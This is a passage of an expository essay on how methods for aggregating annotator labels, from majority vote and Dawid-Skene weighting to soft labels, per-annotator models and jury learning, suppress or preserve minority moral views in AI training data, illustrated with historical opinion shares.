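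Developers also choose annotators by their past agreement with others. Munir and colleagues point out that this raises scores on the usual measures of data quality, because agreement rises when a developer removes the annotators who differ most. High agreement in a published dataset may therefore show only how strictly the developer screened the annotators.

### How Dawid-Skene weighting works

A developer can give unreliable annotators' votes less weight instead of removing them. The best-known way comes from Dawid and Skene's method of estimating hidden true labels. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators' errors are independent once the true label is given. In its general form, the method estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each true label, since an annotator may often miss insults but rarely mistake a harmless comment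 for one.

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe a simpler procedure in which each annotator has a single accuracy. For yes-or-no items, it goes as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional label.
2. For each annotator, calculate *a*, the share of their answers that match the provisional labels.
3. Vote again, giving each annotator's vote the weight ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and update the labels.
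4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The weight comes from the rules of probability. If both answers are equally likely at first and an annotator is right with probability *a*, her vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds that "wrong" is the true label by *a*/(1 − *a*). With independent annotators these factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the weight of each vote is the logarithm of its factor.

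An annotator with *a* = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with *a* = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. At 0.5 the weight is zero, because the annotator does no better than a coin toss. At 0.4 it is −0.41, so the vote of someone who disagrees with the inferred labels 60% of the time counts as evidence against her own view. For example, her vote that slavery is wrong raises the estimated probability that it isn't.

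Reversing a worker's answers is the right treatment if he has confused the two buttons, since it recovers what he meant. Weighting also helps when many workers answer at random. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which careless workers are so numerous that their answers outweigh those of the competent ones. Majority vote performs badly there, while Dawid-Skene can identify the competent workers and give their answers more weight.

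When dissent is sincere, the same steps can erase a view that a plain vote would have partly kept. In a hypothetical dataset from 1968, every item depends on whether interracial marriage is acceptable. A random panel of five judges each item, everyone judges many items, and nobody mislabels an item by mistake. Since 20% of Americans approved, the first vote gives 5.8% of items an approving label. Annotators who disapprove match 97.3% of these provisional labels, and those who approve match 18.1%, so their weights are 3.58 and −1.51. In the second vote, every approving label disappears. Even a panel of five people who all approve now produces the label "unacceptable", because their negative weights turn their unanimous approval into strong evidence for the opposite answer.

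The views of larger minorities disappear from the labels only slightly later. A 40% minority, as on same-sex relations in 2001, would get 31.7% of the labels in the first vote, 1.0% in the second and none in the third.

Most datasets cover many subjects, which reduces the effect. If only one item in ten concerned interracial marriage and everyone agreed about the rest, an annotator who approved of it would match about 92% of the labels and have a weight of 2.4. But those who disapproved would have a weight of 5.9, so two of them would still outvote three who approved. The danger is greatest in a dataset about a single controversy, such as the treatment of farmed animals.

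The majority wins largely because the procedure starts from the majority's answers. In this simple model, reversing every label and every annotator's accuracy explains the votes equally well. If the developer had started from the approving answers instead, the procedure would have settled on those and given negative weights to the people who disapproved. Li and Yu warn that such methods can settle on a poor solution after a bad start, but on a moral question a developer cannot check which start is bad.

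Weighting can also fail when annotators' competence varies by subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates* describes a dataset with two types of item, in which Dawid-Skene does worse than majority vote because it gives most weight to workers who are expert in only one type, and then mislabels the other. It might have failed in the same way on a Syracusan dataset, by giving great weight to citizens who were right about most things but wrong about slavery.

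### Telling sincere dissent from carelessness

Sincere dissent can leave a pattern that independent errors are very unlikely to produce, such as the same fifth of the annotators disagreeing with the rest on the same items every time. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use this pattern to estimate one true label for each group of annotators instead of one for everybody. They tested the method on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, who judged 500 items with five votes per item. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but they became less accurate on the minority's opinions as the two groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of the opinions of both groups. When the rate of random answers rose from zero to 25%, its accuracy for the minority fell by only 4.22% on average.

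The simulation suits the method because everyone in a simulated group shares the same opinions and the developer knows who belongs to which group. Moral dissenters may not share a demographic group. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group annotators by how they answer instead, but dissenters do not always answer alike. In Davani and colleagues' data, the smallest of the six moral clusters contained the people who agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements, and their ratings agreed less with each other's than with everyone else's. The cluster may have included both independent thinkers and careless annotators.

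A developer can also test annotators individually by repeating questions. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the same ten answers the second time. Someone who always presses the same button will pass that test, so the developer should reword some of the repeated questions to make the same opinion require the opposite answer. The developer can also check which topics an annotator disagrees with others about. An opponent of slavery would differ from his neighbours about slavery but agree with them about theft, whereas a careless annotator's errors would be spread over both.

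Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, took 100 posts on which annotators had disagreed from each of two sexism datasets. An expert called a minority label valid if she could explain and justify it, and noise if it seemed arbitrary. She judged 69% of the disagreements valid in the first dataset and 76% in the second. GPT-3.5, an older language model, agreed with her about 87% of the time. At least in these datasets, then, a rule that treats every outvoted label as a mistake is wrong more often than right. But most of the valid disagreements in the second dataset arose because several of its categories fitted the same post, which has little to do with moral dissent.

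The check also assesses only the label, not the person who gave it. An annotator who clicks at random can land on an answer an expert can defend, and one who answers sincerely may have a reason the expert does not recognise. Annotators' own reasons would be better evidence, but someone would still have to decide which reasons count, and an expert in Syracuse might not have accepted a slave's suffering as one.

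### Deleting the contested items

Developers can also avoid disagreement by leaving out the items that cause it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, the 2020 paper that introduced the ETHICS dataset, avoided divisive topics because it tested whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. The annotators lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. Depending on the part of the dataset, an example stayed in only if at least four of five annotators agreed, all three agreed, or a majority of seven agreed. Longer stories came from Reddit, and each needed at least 100 votes, with at least 95% of them on the same side.

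The table applies two of these rules to past opinion, assuming that annotators and voters are random members of the pool.

| Share holding the minority view | Four of five: kept with the majority's label | Four of five: kept with the minority's label | Four of five: deleted | 95% of 100 votes: kept with the majority's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (interracial marriage, US, 1958) | 98.5% | 0.001% | 1.5% | 79% |
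| 20% (interracial marriage, US, 1968) | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% | almost 0 |
| 27% (votes for women, House of Commons, 1867) | 59.1% | 2.1% | 38.8% | almost 0 |
| 40% (same-sex relations, US, 2001) | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% | almost 0 |

These rules keep a model from learning the majority's answer only once dissent is already common. In 1958, nearly every item about interracial marriage would have stayed in the dataset, labelled as a clear case of wrongdoing. By 2001, most items about same-sex relations would have been missing. For a view that is gaining support, deletion is probably better than the majority's label, because the model does not learn that the matter is settled. But if developers delete the same items from the test, they will not find out how the model responds to them.

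Deleting contested examples can also make moral agreement look wider than it is. When annotators in India relabelled examples from ETHICS, they agreed with 93.9% of the labels. This is some evidence that the judgments are not peculiar to English-speaking countries, but the dataset's creators had already removed much of what people disagree about.

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested deleting material from three existing datasets of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Annotators had marked which moral concern each text expressed, such as harm, cheating or betrayal. The researchers compared two ways of finding what to delete.

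One method removes whole items with high entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread. Entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the labels, where *p* is the share of votes each label received. With five annotators, it is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.50 for a four-to-one split and 0.67 for a three-to-two split. One of the paper's examples of a high-entropy item is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers over the death of Freddie Gray, which annotators labelled differently depending on whether they supported the police.

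The other way removes individual judgments. A language model places texts with similar meanings close together. For each judgment, the researchers calculated the text's average distance *d* to other texts with the same label, and its average distance *e* to texts with the nearest other label. The score, or silhouette coefficient, is (*e* − *d*) divided by the larger of *d* and *e*. Suppose one annotator marks a lobster recipe as "harm" when other annotators have marked similar recipes as "non-moral". If *d* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.4, the score is −0.5, and her judgment would be among the first removed. The method would treat the first person to see a moral problem in an ordinary practice the same way.

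Deleting the lowest-scoring judgments improved the trained model's accuracy on all three datasets. Deleting high-entropy items helped on the tweets, made little difference on the Reddit comments and did not help on the news articles, where many passages had only one annotator and so no recorded disagreement. Deleting the same amount at random helped on none of them, so the gains did not come merely from having less data.

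Mokhberian and colleagues recommend taking care not to remove the judgments of particular groups, and suggest giving priority to those of minorities. Their results are weak evidence that deletion makes a model better at moral judgment. They deleted material before splitting the rest into training and test sets, which made the test easier too, and they used majority votes as the test's correct answers. The model therefore improved at predicting the majority's answer on texts with much of the disagreement removed.

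## Labels that keep the disagreement

A developer can keep every judgment and train a model on all of them, instead of deleting contested items or outvoting the dissenters before training. Methods that do this preserve much more dissent than a majority vote, but only if the panel includes a dissenter. A system that has to act must still turn the preserved disagreement into one answer.

### Publishing every judgment

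The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish each annotator's label for each item. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, observed that most datasets with several annotators per item contain only the majority label or the percentage who chose each label. They blamed a habit of treating annotators as interchangeable, and asked dataset creators to release each annotator's labels under an anonymous number, with the annotator's consent.

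Recording each annotator's number with their answers matters because percentages do not show who disagreed. Suppose that on each of ten items about slavery, one annotator in five disagrees with the rest. The percentages are the same whether ten people each clicked the wrong button once or one person disagreed ten times. With numbered answers, readers can tell these cases apart, and later researchers can recount the votes under another rule.

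Numbering answers by annotator can also reveal who the annotators are, because a long record of someone's moral judgments can identify them, especially in a small pool. People whose dissent puts them in danger, as Bentham's did, may therefore refuse consent and be missing even from a dataset that publishes every answer it collects.

### Training on the shares

A soft label keeps the shares of the votes and drops the names. If *p*ₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to that answer, the penalty in training is the cross-entropy

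*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ,

where the sum covers all the permitted answers. The table compares the penalties for an item from 1968, when 20% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, under the gold label "unacceptable" and under a soft label that matches that share.

| Probability the model gives to "acceptable" | Penalty with the gold label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
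| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.93 |

As in the lobster example, only the soft-label penalty rises again when the model becomes too certain. Each training step moves the model's score for an answer in proportion to the gap between *p* and *q*. If the model gives "acceptable" 5%, the soft label therefore produces an upward push of 0.15, while the gold label produces a downward push of 0.05.

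Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three datasets: one about whether a sentence follows from another, one about politeness and one of ambiguous pictures. They measured how far each model's probabilities were from the annotators' shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the cross-entropy penalty that a perfect match would avoid. Soft labels reduced this divergence by 32% on average. They also raised accuracy on the first dataset from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference on the other two. Soft labels therefore seem to do little harm to accuracy, although none of the three datasets concerns morals.

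A developer can get the same effect without putting the shares into the formula. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one annotator's vote at random for each picture every time the model went through the data, and trained on that vote as if it were the gold label. In the 1968 example, the model would be given the penalty for "acceptable" 20% of the time and the penalty for "unacceptable" 80% of the time, which averages to exactly the soft-label penalty.

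In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments on pictures, the two methods did equally well when the model had all the votes, about fifty per picture. With only five votes per picture, random draws did slightly better, probably because five votes are a poor estimate of what fifty people would say. But when they kept the same drawn vote for many passes through the data, the results became steadily worse. Datasets with one annotator per item may have the same problem. They preserve a minority's share on average, but a model that repeatedly sees the same single vote may memorise it instead of learning the share.

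### One output for each annotator

A model trained on soft labels can learn that a fifth of annotators disagree, but not whether the same people disagree each time. Mostafazadeh Davani and her co-authors built models that could learn this. Their main data were 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network. Eighteen annotators had marked the posts as hate speech or not, with at least three judging each post.

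In the most successful design, the language model BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. Eighteen small output layers, one per annotator, then predict how each annotator would label the post. The training penalty is based only on predictions for annotators who judged that post. All eighteen layers share the same language model, so the predictions for each annotator also benefit from posts that only others judged.

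The researchers took a majority vote of the eighteen predictions and compared it with the majority label. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and seldom flags harmless ones. The design scored 59.5, against 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels, and took about two minutes longer to train. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, presumably because each learned only from the posts that one annotator had labeled.

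A likely reason for the gain is that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different panels, one may be labeled hate speech and the other not. Similarly, about 6% of randomly chosen five-person panels in 1968 would have approved of interracial marriage, and the rest would not. A model that learns each person's answers avoids that noise.

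But a final majority vote of all the outputs works like a vote by a larger panel. A view held by 20% of people would win a majority on about 10% of three-person panels and well under 1% of eighteen-person panels. The design keeps the dissent through training, but the final vote removes it more thoroughly than the original vote would have. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues leave the choice of the last step open. They warn that a developer who reweights the outputs to match the majority better could marginalise dissenters more than a plain vote does.

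The design also needs many judgments from each person. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit comments, it outperformed the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers left out the 29 people who had judged fewer than 1,000 comments, it did so on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Excluding people with few judgments would also exclude any dissenters among them.

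Dissent predicted by a model is weaker evidence than dissent recorded from annotators. Every annotator who judged a Gab post declaring that it is fine to be a Nazi called it hate speech, but only 44% of the model's outputs did. The other outputs might reflect what annotators who didn't judge the post would have said, or they might be mistakes.

### A description of each annotator

Giving each annotator a separate output takes a lot of computation when a dataset has thousands of annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models that instead represent each annotator as a short list of numbers, learned during training and combined with the model's representation of the text. Annotators who answer alike end up with similar lists, so the model can estimate how someone who has judged only a few items would judge others. Jury learning builds on this idea and bases its decision on the predicted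 judgments of a chosen mix of annotators.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested two ways of describing annotators, using 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, an annotator could mark a virtue (such as loyalty), a vice (such as betrayal) or neither.

The simpler version describes each annotator with three numbers, which the model adds to its scores for the three possible answers on every tweet. The richer version describes each annotator with 771 numbers, which determine how features of the text affect that person's predicted answer. The average F1 score for predicting individual answers was 62.6 with neither version, 66.8 with the simpler one and 72.8 with the richer one.

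For an annotator in Syracuse who opposed slavery, the simpler version can learn only that he says "wrong" more often than other people, so it would raise his predicted disapproval of everything, including broken promises and rude remarks. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned numbers with a plain count of how often each annotator used each answer, the simpler version did about as well. The richer version could in principle learn that he objects specifically to one person owning another, but only if he had judged enough items about slavery.

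Ren and colleagues used the richer version to predict all 23 annotators' answers to each tweet, averaged the predicted probabilities and took the most likely answer. This matched the combined human label substantially less well than an ordinary model did. Some groups of annotators had hardly any tweets in common, so the model had to predict people's answers on subjects they had never judged. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many uses need a single answer and that their method does not yet supply a good one.

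Their study is the closest of these experiments to moral judgment, but its annotators labeled which moral concerns a tweet expressed, not whether the tweet was right. A slave owner and an abolitionist might agree that a statement appeals to fairness and still disagree about slavery.

### When almost nobody dissents

All these methods depend on at least one annotator expressing the minority view. In 1958, when 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, a random panel of five would have had an 81.5% chance (0.96⁵) of including nobody who approved. The soft label from such a panel would give approval no weight, just like the gold label. A panel would have needed at least 74 members to have a 95% chance of including someone who approved (0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.049).

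| Share holding the view | Panels of five with no dissenter | Panel needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (interracial marriage, US, 1958) | 81.5% | 74 |
| 11% (same-sex relations, Britain, 1987) | 55.8% | 26 |
| 20% (interracial marriage, US, 1968) | 32.8% | 14 |
| 27% (votes for women, House of Commons, 1867) | 20.7% | 10 |
| 40% (same-sex relations, US, 2001) | 7.8% | 6 |

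One dissenter shows that a view exists, but not how common it is. If 4% of people hold the view, a panel of five that happens to include one of them produces a soft label of 20%, five times the true share. A developer would need about 370 people to estimate that share to within two percentage points.

The loss is smaller if many items raise the same question and new people judge each one. In the earlier example of 1,000 items from 1958, most soft labels would be 0%, but their average would still be 4%, and a model that recognises the common question can learn that average. Fifteen items with 75 annotators in total would have about the same chance of including a dissenter as one panel of 74. This doesn't help when a question comes up only once or twice, as slavery might in a Syracusan dataset about good manners.

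When the same people judge every item, the chance of including a minority view depends on how many people there are, however many judgments each one makes. If 4% of people hold a view, a pool of 18 annotators, as in the Gab data, would have a 48% chance of including none of them. For a pool of 23, as in the moral tweets, the chance would be 39%.

Even when the rare view is in the data, training does little to make the model learn it. Understating a 20% share as 5% adds an avoidable penalty of 0.14 per item, while understating a 4% share as 1% adds only 0.026. Both estimates are too low by a factor of four, but correcting the first reduces the penalty about five times as much.

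### Predicting people who disagree with everyone

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods designed to preserve disagreement work as well for dissenters as for other people. The researchers ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, covering subjects such as hate speech, humour, politeness and emotion. They gave each algorithm most of the judgments and had it predict some that they had held back.

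The study measured how much each annotator disagreed with the others. For each item an annotator judged, it calculated the share of the other annotators who gave a different answer, then averaged these shares. In the example of the boiled lobster and the cancelled dinner, all four of the others disagreed with the woman who chose the lobster, so she scores 1 on that item. Each of the others disagreed with one person in four and scores 0.25.

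They measured an algorithm's error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the squared width of the rating scale, which makes errors on five-point and hundred-point scales comparable. They compared annotators only within the same dataset and for the same algorithm, to keep difficult datasets from distorting the result.

Error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On yes-or-no questions with firm predictions, that would mean about two and a half more mistakes per hundred judgments for an annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average. The result did not depend on any one family of algorithms. The number of items an annotator had judged made no significant difference, so collecting more answers from dissenters may not close the gap.

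*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, a study of how people interpret the connection between two passages of text, reports a similar result. Its annotator-specific model was notably worse at predicting the labels of workers who rarely agreed with the majority.

The way these models combine data across annotators could explain part of the gap. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful ones make up for a shortage of data on each person by using data from similar annotators or from the whole pool. A simple version might start with the pool's 4% approval rate and give it the weight of ten judgments. If an annotator then approves of interracial marriage five times out of five, the model estimates a (0.4 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 36%, chance that she will approve the next time. It would keep predicting that she disapproves until she had approved ten times, whereas its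 predictions for someone who shares the majority's view would be correct from the start.

Careless annotators may also explain some of the association, which would be less worrying. Annotators who click at random often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their labels, so some association would appear even if the algorithms predicted every sincere dissenter perfectly. The study is correlational, and its measure does not separate consistent objectors from careless annotators.

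It also has only two datasets on moral norms, out of 46, and both come from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data. In both, annotators rated how widely people believe a norm, from "no one believes" to "universally true". This question leaves out the annotator's own opinion, as does the ETHICS instruction to answer as a typical person would. The finding of Lowmanstone and colleagues is therefore good evidence that current methods serve unusual annotators less well, but only indirect evidence about moral dissenters.

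### One answer from many

Even if a model has perfectly learned the share of annotators who chose each label, a content filter must still publish or block a comment, and an assistant must still decide whether to help with a request. The developer has to choose a rule for turning those shares into an action.

The usual rule is to take the answer with the largest share. This gives consistent answers but discards the disagreement that the soft labels kept, so a 4% view disappears from the output just as it does with a gold label. Soft labels probably reduce accuracy so little in Singh and colleagues' experiments because the two kinds of model often give the highest probability to the same answer and differ only in how high that probability is.

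A system can instead choose answers at random, in proportion to how many people gave each one. Based on the House of Commons vote on women's suffrage in 1867, it would have answered yes 27% of the time. The minority view would appear in some of the output, which may suit a writing tool or a simulated debate. But if the system decided who could register to vote, two women with identical claims could get opposite answers. Researchers can check whether a model behaves this way with the method in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which involves asking the model a question as many times as there were human judgments and comparing the shares of each answer.

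Random choice is also less accurate than following the majority when the majority is probably right. If the majority is right 90% of the time, choosing in proportion to a 73–27 split gives the right answer only about 68% of the time. Random choice does better only if the majority is more likely to be wrong than right, and then following the minority every time would be better still.

A system can show the spread of answers instead of choosing one. In Britain in 1987, it could have reported that 11% of people saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations. That would have been honest, and a gay reader would have learned that some people agreed with him, but not why. Other readers might have taken the remaining 89% as proof that such relations were wrong. The percentage also depends on the question asked, as the American polls on gay rights in 1977 showed, so the system needs to include the exact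 wording.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) suggests presenting competing views in balance when they are equally justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus, because balance would then exaggerate the views of outliers. This advice is sensible if the person applying it already knows whether the consensus is justified, but most people in Britain in 1987 would have called their consensus justified and given the dissenters 11% of the space.

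Finally, a system can decline to answer when people are divided. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a human reviewer. They measure division by the variance of the predicted votes, *p*(1 − *p*), which ranges from 0 for unanimity to 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when their model was right about the majority label and 0.170 when it was wrong. The 1867 split on women's suffrage gives 0.197, so a system would probably have declined to rule on it. But the 4% approval of interracial marriage in 1958 gives only 0.038, slightly less than the average of 0.040 for posts that the model correctly judged harmless, so the system would have condemned interracial marriage without sending the case to a reviewer. Like deleting contested items, declining mainly protects views that are already common, and a reviewer from the same pool would usually side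 with the majority anyway.

The effect of a system's declining to answer depends on who needs the answer. When the Quaker meetings of 1688 declined to judge the Germantown petition, slaveholders carried on as before, so the lack of a judgment favoured them. In 1937, about a third of Americans did not favour compulsory sterilisation, which would have given the labels a variance of 0.22. If a system had declined to answer at that variance, and surgeons had needed its approval to operate, the refusal would have protected the patients. A developer who lets a system decline should therefore also decide what happens by default, which is a moral choice that the share of annotators on each side cannot settle.

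### Keeping bigoted dissent too

One objection to all these methods is that they preserve bigoted dissent as faithfully as reforming dissent. By 2021, 94% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. A soft label would give the 6% who did not more weight than it would have given the 4% who approved in 1958. It records only the size of each group, so it cannot distinguish these two minorities from each other or from the 2% who voted for the Prohibition Party in 1892.

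The harm from keeping bigoted votes in the labels depends on how the system chooses an answer. If it always picks the answer with the most votes, the 6% who condemn a couple for their races never affect what it does. If it picks at random in proportion to the votes, about one answer in seventeen would condemn the couple. A developer can also keep the bigoted votes in the published data, for researchers who may want to study them, without letting them influence the system's behaviour. But the developer then needs a reason to treat some dissenters differently from others.

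Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that not every minority position deserves preservation, but argue that disagreement is worth keeping when it helps people know more. It does so when dissenters have experience or skills that the majority lacks, or when answering them makes people produce better evidence. Disagreement among well-informed people is also a reason for everyone to be less confident. These benefits do not depend on the question being a matter of taste, so someone who thinks slavery was wrong regardless of the vote can accept the argument.

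Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people who suffer a form of oppression and have worked with others to understand and resist it often know things about it that other people miss. On this view, belonging to the group is not enough to give someone this knowledge, and outsiders can gain it by taking part in that work. Adding annotators from a marginalised group may therefore bring in none of the relevant knowledge while leading the developer to believe it has. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead, and asking annotators to justify their answers. Developers can then give less weight to judgments that rest on a fallacy and more to those that several people reached through independent reasoning.

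This standard does fairly well on the historical cases. People who had escaped from slavery knew what it did to families, and the Quaker meetings of 1688 could learn little about this from their own members. Many supporters of eugenics in 1900 had scientific training, but probably few knew what it was like to live in an asylum and face sterilisation, so the standard would have favoured the inmates. People who still opposed interracial marriage in 2021 probably knew little about such marriages that the couples did not.

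This standard works less well for prohibition. The wives of violent drunkards had suffered from alcohol, organised against it and understood its effects better than most voters did. Their dissent met the standard and was worth keeping because they were right about the violence, even though the ban failed. The standard identifies people who know something important, but it does not guarantee that their proposed remedy is good.

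As with Anderson's test of how opinion changed, whoever applies the standard must first decide whose experience counts. Tests of fairness offer little help because most of them, according to Xu and Jurgens, measure differences between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair. A developer who cannot tell which dissenters have relevant knowledge can still keep all their votes and ask for their reasons. Later readers could then apply a better standard, although whether strong reasons identify the dissent that will last is a separate question.

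## Jury methods, on screen and in court

A developer who has kept every annotator's votes must still decide whose votes count when a system needs a single answer. If the developer takes the most common answer, the result depends on who happened to be in the pool. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes the choice explicit. It predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new item, and the developer picks a mix of annotators, such as six women and six men, whose predicted votes settle the answer. Unlike these simulated jurors, court jurors meet, and since the 1950s researchers have studied what happens when a few of them disagree with the rest.

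### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and had also given details such as their gender, race, age and politics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. The system handles a new comment as follows:

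1. A model combines a description of the comment, a description of an annotator and a description of the groups she belongs to, and predicts her rating. It does this for every annotator. Film recommendation services use similar models, but they can usually draw on other people's ratings of the same film, whereas nobody has rated the new comment.
2. The developer fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, such as a conservative or a Black woman. The developer can also name individual annotators.
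3. The program draws annotators who fit the descriptions at random, and repeats the draw to form 100 juries.
4. It averages the predicted ratings in each jury, or takes a majority vote if the question is yes-or-no. The verdict is that of the median jury, the one in the middle when all 100 stand in order of their results.
5. A display shows how many juries reached each verdict, how each juror voted and how that juror compares with the rest of her group.

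The developer can make the seat allocation depend on the subject, for instance by giving women six of the twelve seats when a post contains "#metoo". The system can also search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict. If group *k* now has *p*ₖ seats, the system looks for new numbers *q*ₖ that minimise Σ(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)², while the seats still add up to twelve and the jury's average falls on the other side of the threshold.

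This search shows that one seat can change the verdict. In the invented slave society described earlier, 90% of the slaves and 5% of the free people think slavery is wrong. With six seats for each group, the median jury splits six to six. With seven seats for slaves and five for free people, it condemns slavery by seven votes to five.

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of comments it had not seen. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was larger for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When predicting the average rating for each of 550 groups of ten annotators, the model had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

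A version of the model given each annotator's groups but not their past ratings had an error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from information about individuals. This is encouraging for people whose moral views differ from those of others in their groups. But developers will usually fill the jury seats by group, which makes little use of the model's information about individuals. Average errors can also hide worse predictions for lone dissenters, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found that such models generally predict dissenters' ratings less accurately.

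### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each choose a twelve-person jury for an imaginary social media platform. Two misunderstood one of the options, which left 16 juries to analyse. On average, these had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's annotators would have supplied. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups attacked in the sample comments.

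The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions between toxic and not toxic, mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose label changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new labels were better. Some of the changes may come from the model rather than the choice of jurors, because the jury model predicted the averages of existing groups more accurately.

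Gordon and colleagues warn that if a developer seats racist jurors, "the resulting model will be racist", and that a company could blame an unpopular decision on its jury. They recommend publishing the make-up of every jury so that others can contest it, much as lawyers in an American court can object when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason.

A later system automates more of the jury selection. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the jurors are language models that assess the output of other models, and a program picks the jurors it predicts will be most reliable for each item. On tasks such as checking whether a summary is complete, these juries matched human experts better than a single judge or a fixed jury did. This method makes sense when experts know the answer. On a moral question, however, a "reliable" juror would just be one that agrees with the experts, who may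 be wrong.

### A random jury and a chosen one

If the developer fills all twelve seats at random, jury learning works like a majority vote by a larger panel. A view held by 4% of the pool, as approval of interracial marriage was in 1958, gets seven or more seats about once in nine million juries. A view with 40% support gets them on 15.8% of juries. But the program draws 100 juries and uses the median one, which for that view has five supporters and seven opponents, so the minority can't win through a lucky draw.

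In 1968, when 20% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, the median jury would have included two people who approved. The display would have shown their votes, but users of the finished system would still have received the majority's answer.

A minority view therefore wins only if someone deliberately seats people who hold it. A pool as large as the one Gordon and colleagues used would include about 690 people who held a view shared by 4% of the population, more than enough for a jury. The developer would have to know who they were and want them to decide. In 1958, a developer who wanted supporters of interracial marriage to decide probably already approved of it and could have written the label without a jury. A developer in 1900 could have used the same method to seat twelve eugenicists.

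Seating people by race is less direct, and it would have had little effect. In 1968, 56% of non-white and 17% of white adults approved of interracial marriage. A jury of six non-white and six white adults would have averaged between four and five votes for approval. With eleven non-white jurors and one white juror, the median jury would have tied six to six. Only a jury with no white members would have had a majority for approval more often than not.

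### Seating the people affected

One way to fill the jury seats without hindsight is to give them to the people a practice affects. Mill used a similar principle in 1867 when he argued that women who paid taxes should be represented, and many of the moderators came close to it when they gave seats to the targets of abusive comments.

Votes for women are a good case for the rule, because the House of Commons was in effect a jury of men who guessed at what women wanted. Six seats for women would have replaced the guesses with predictions based on women's own answers. But if the men on the jury had supported the change at the House's rate of 27%, the average jury would have had a majority in favour only if more than 73% of women supported it, and nobody knows whether they did. If Samuel Laing was right that nine women in ten were against it, the jury would have rejected women's suffrage too.

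The rule would also have helped the inmates of American asylums, whom the 1937 poll on sterilisation hardly reached. The rule is harder to apply to same-sex relations, because the developer would need to know which annotators were gay. Gordon and colleagues point out that sexual orientation is both private and useful for choosing a diverse jury, and that an attacker might recover it from the data.

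The rule has a gap when applied to slavery, because abolition affects slave owners as well as slaves. In the invented example, giving both groups equal seats produced only a tie. The rule would have to give more weight to those who suffer from a practice than to those who profit from it. That is itself a moral judgment, though one that many Quakers of 1688 could have accepted. For prohibition, the rule would have seated the families of violent drunkards alongside moderate drinkers and brewery workers, and the verdict would have depended on how many seats each group got.

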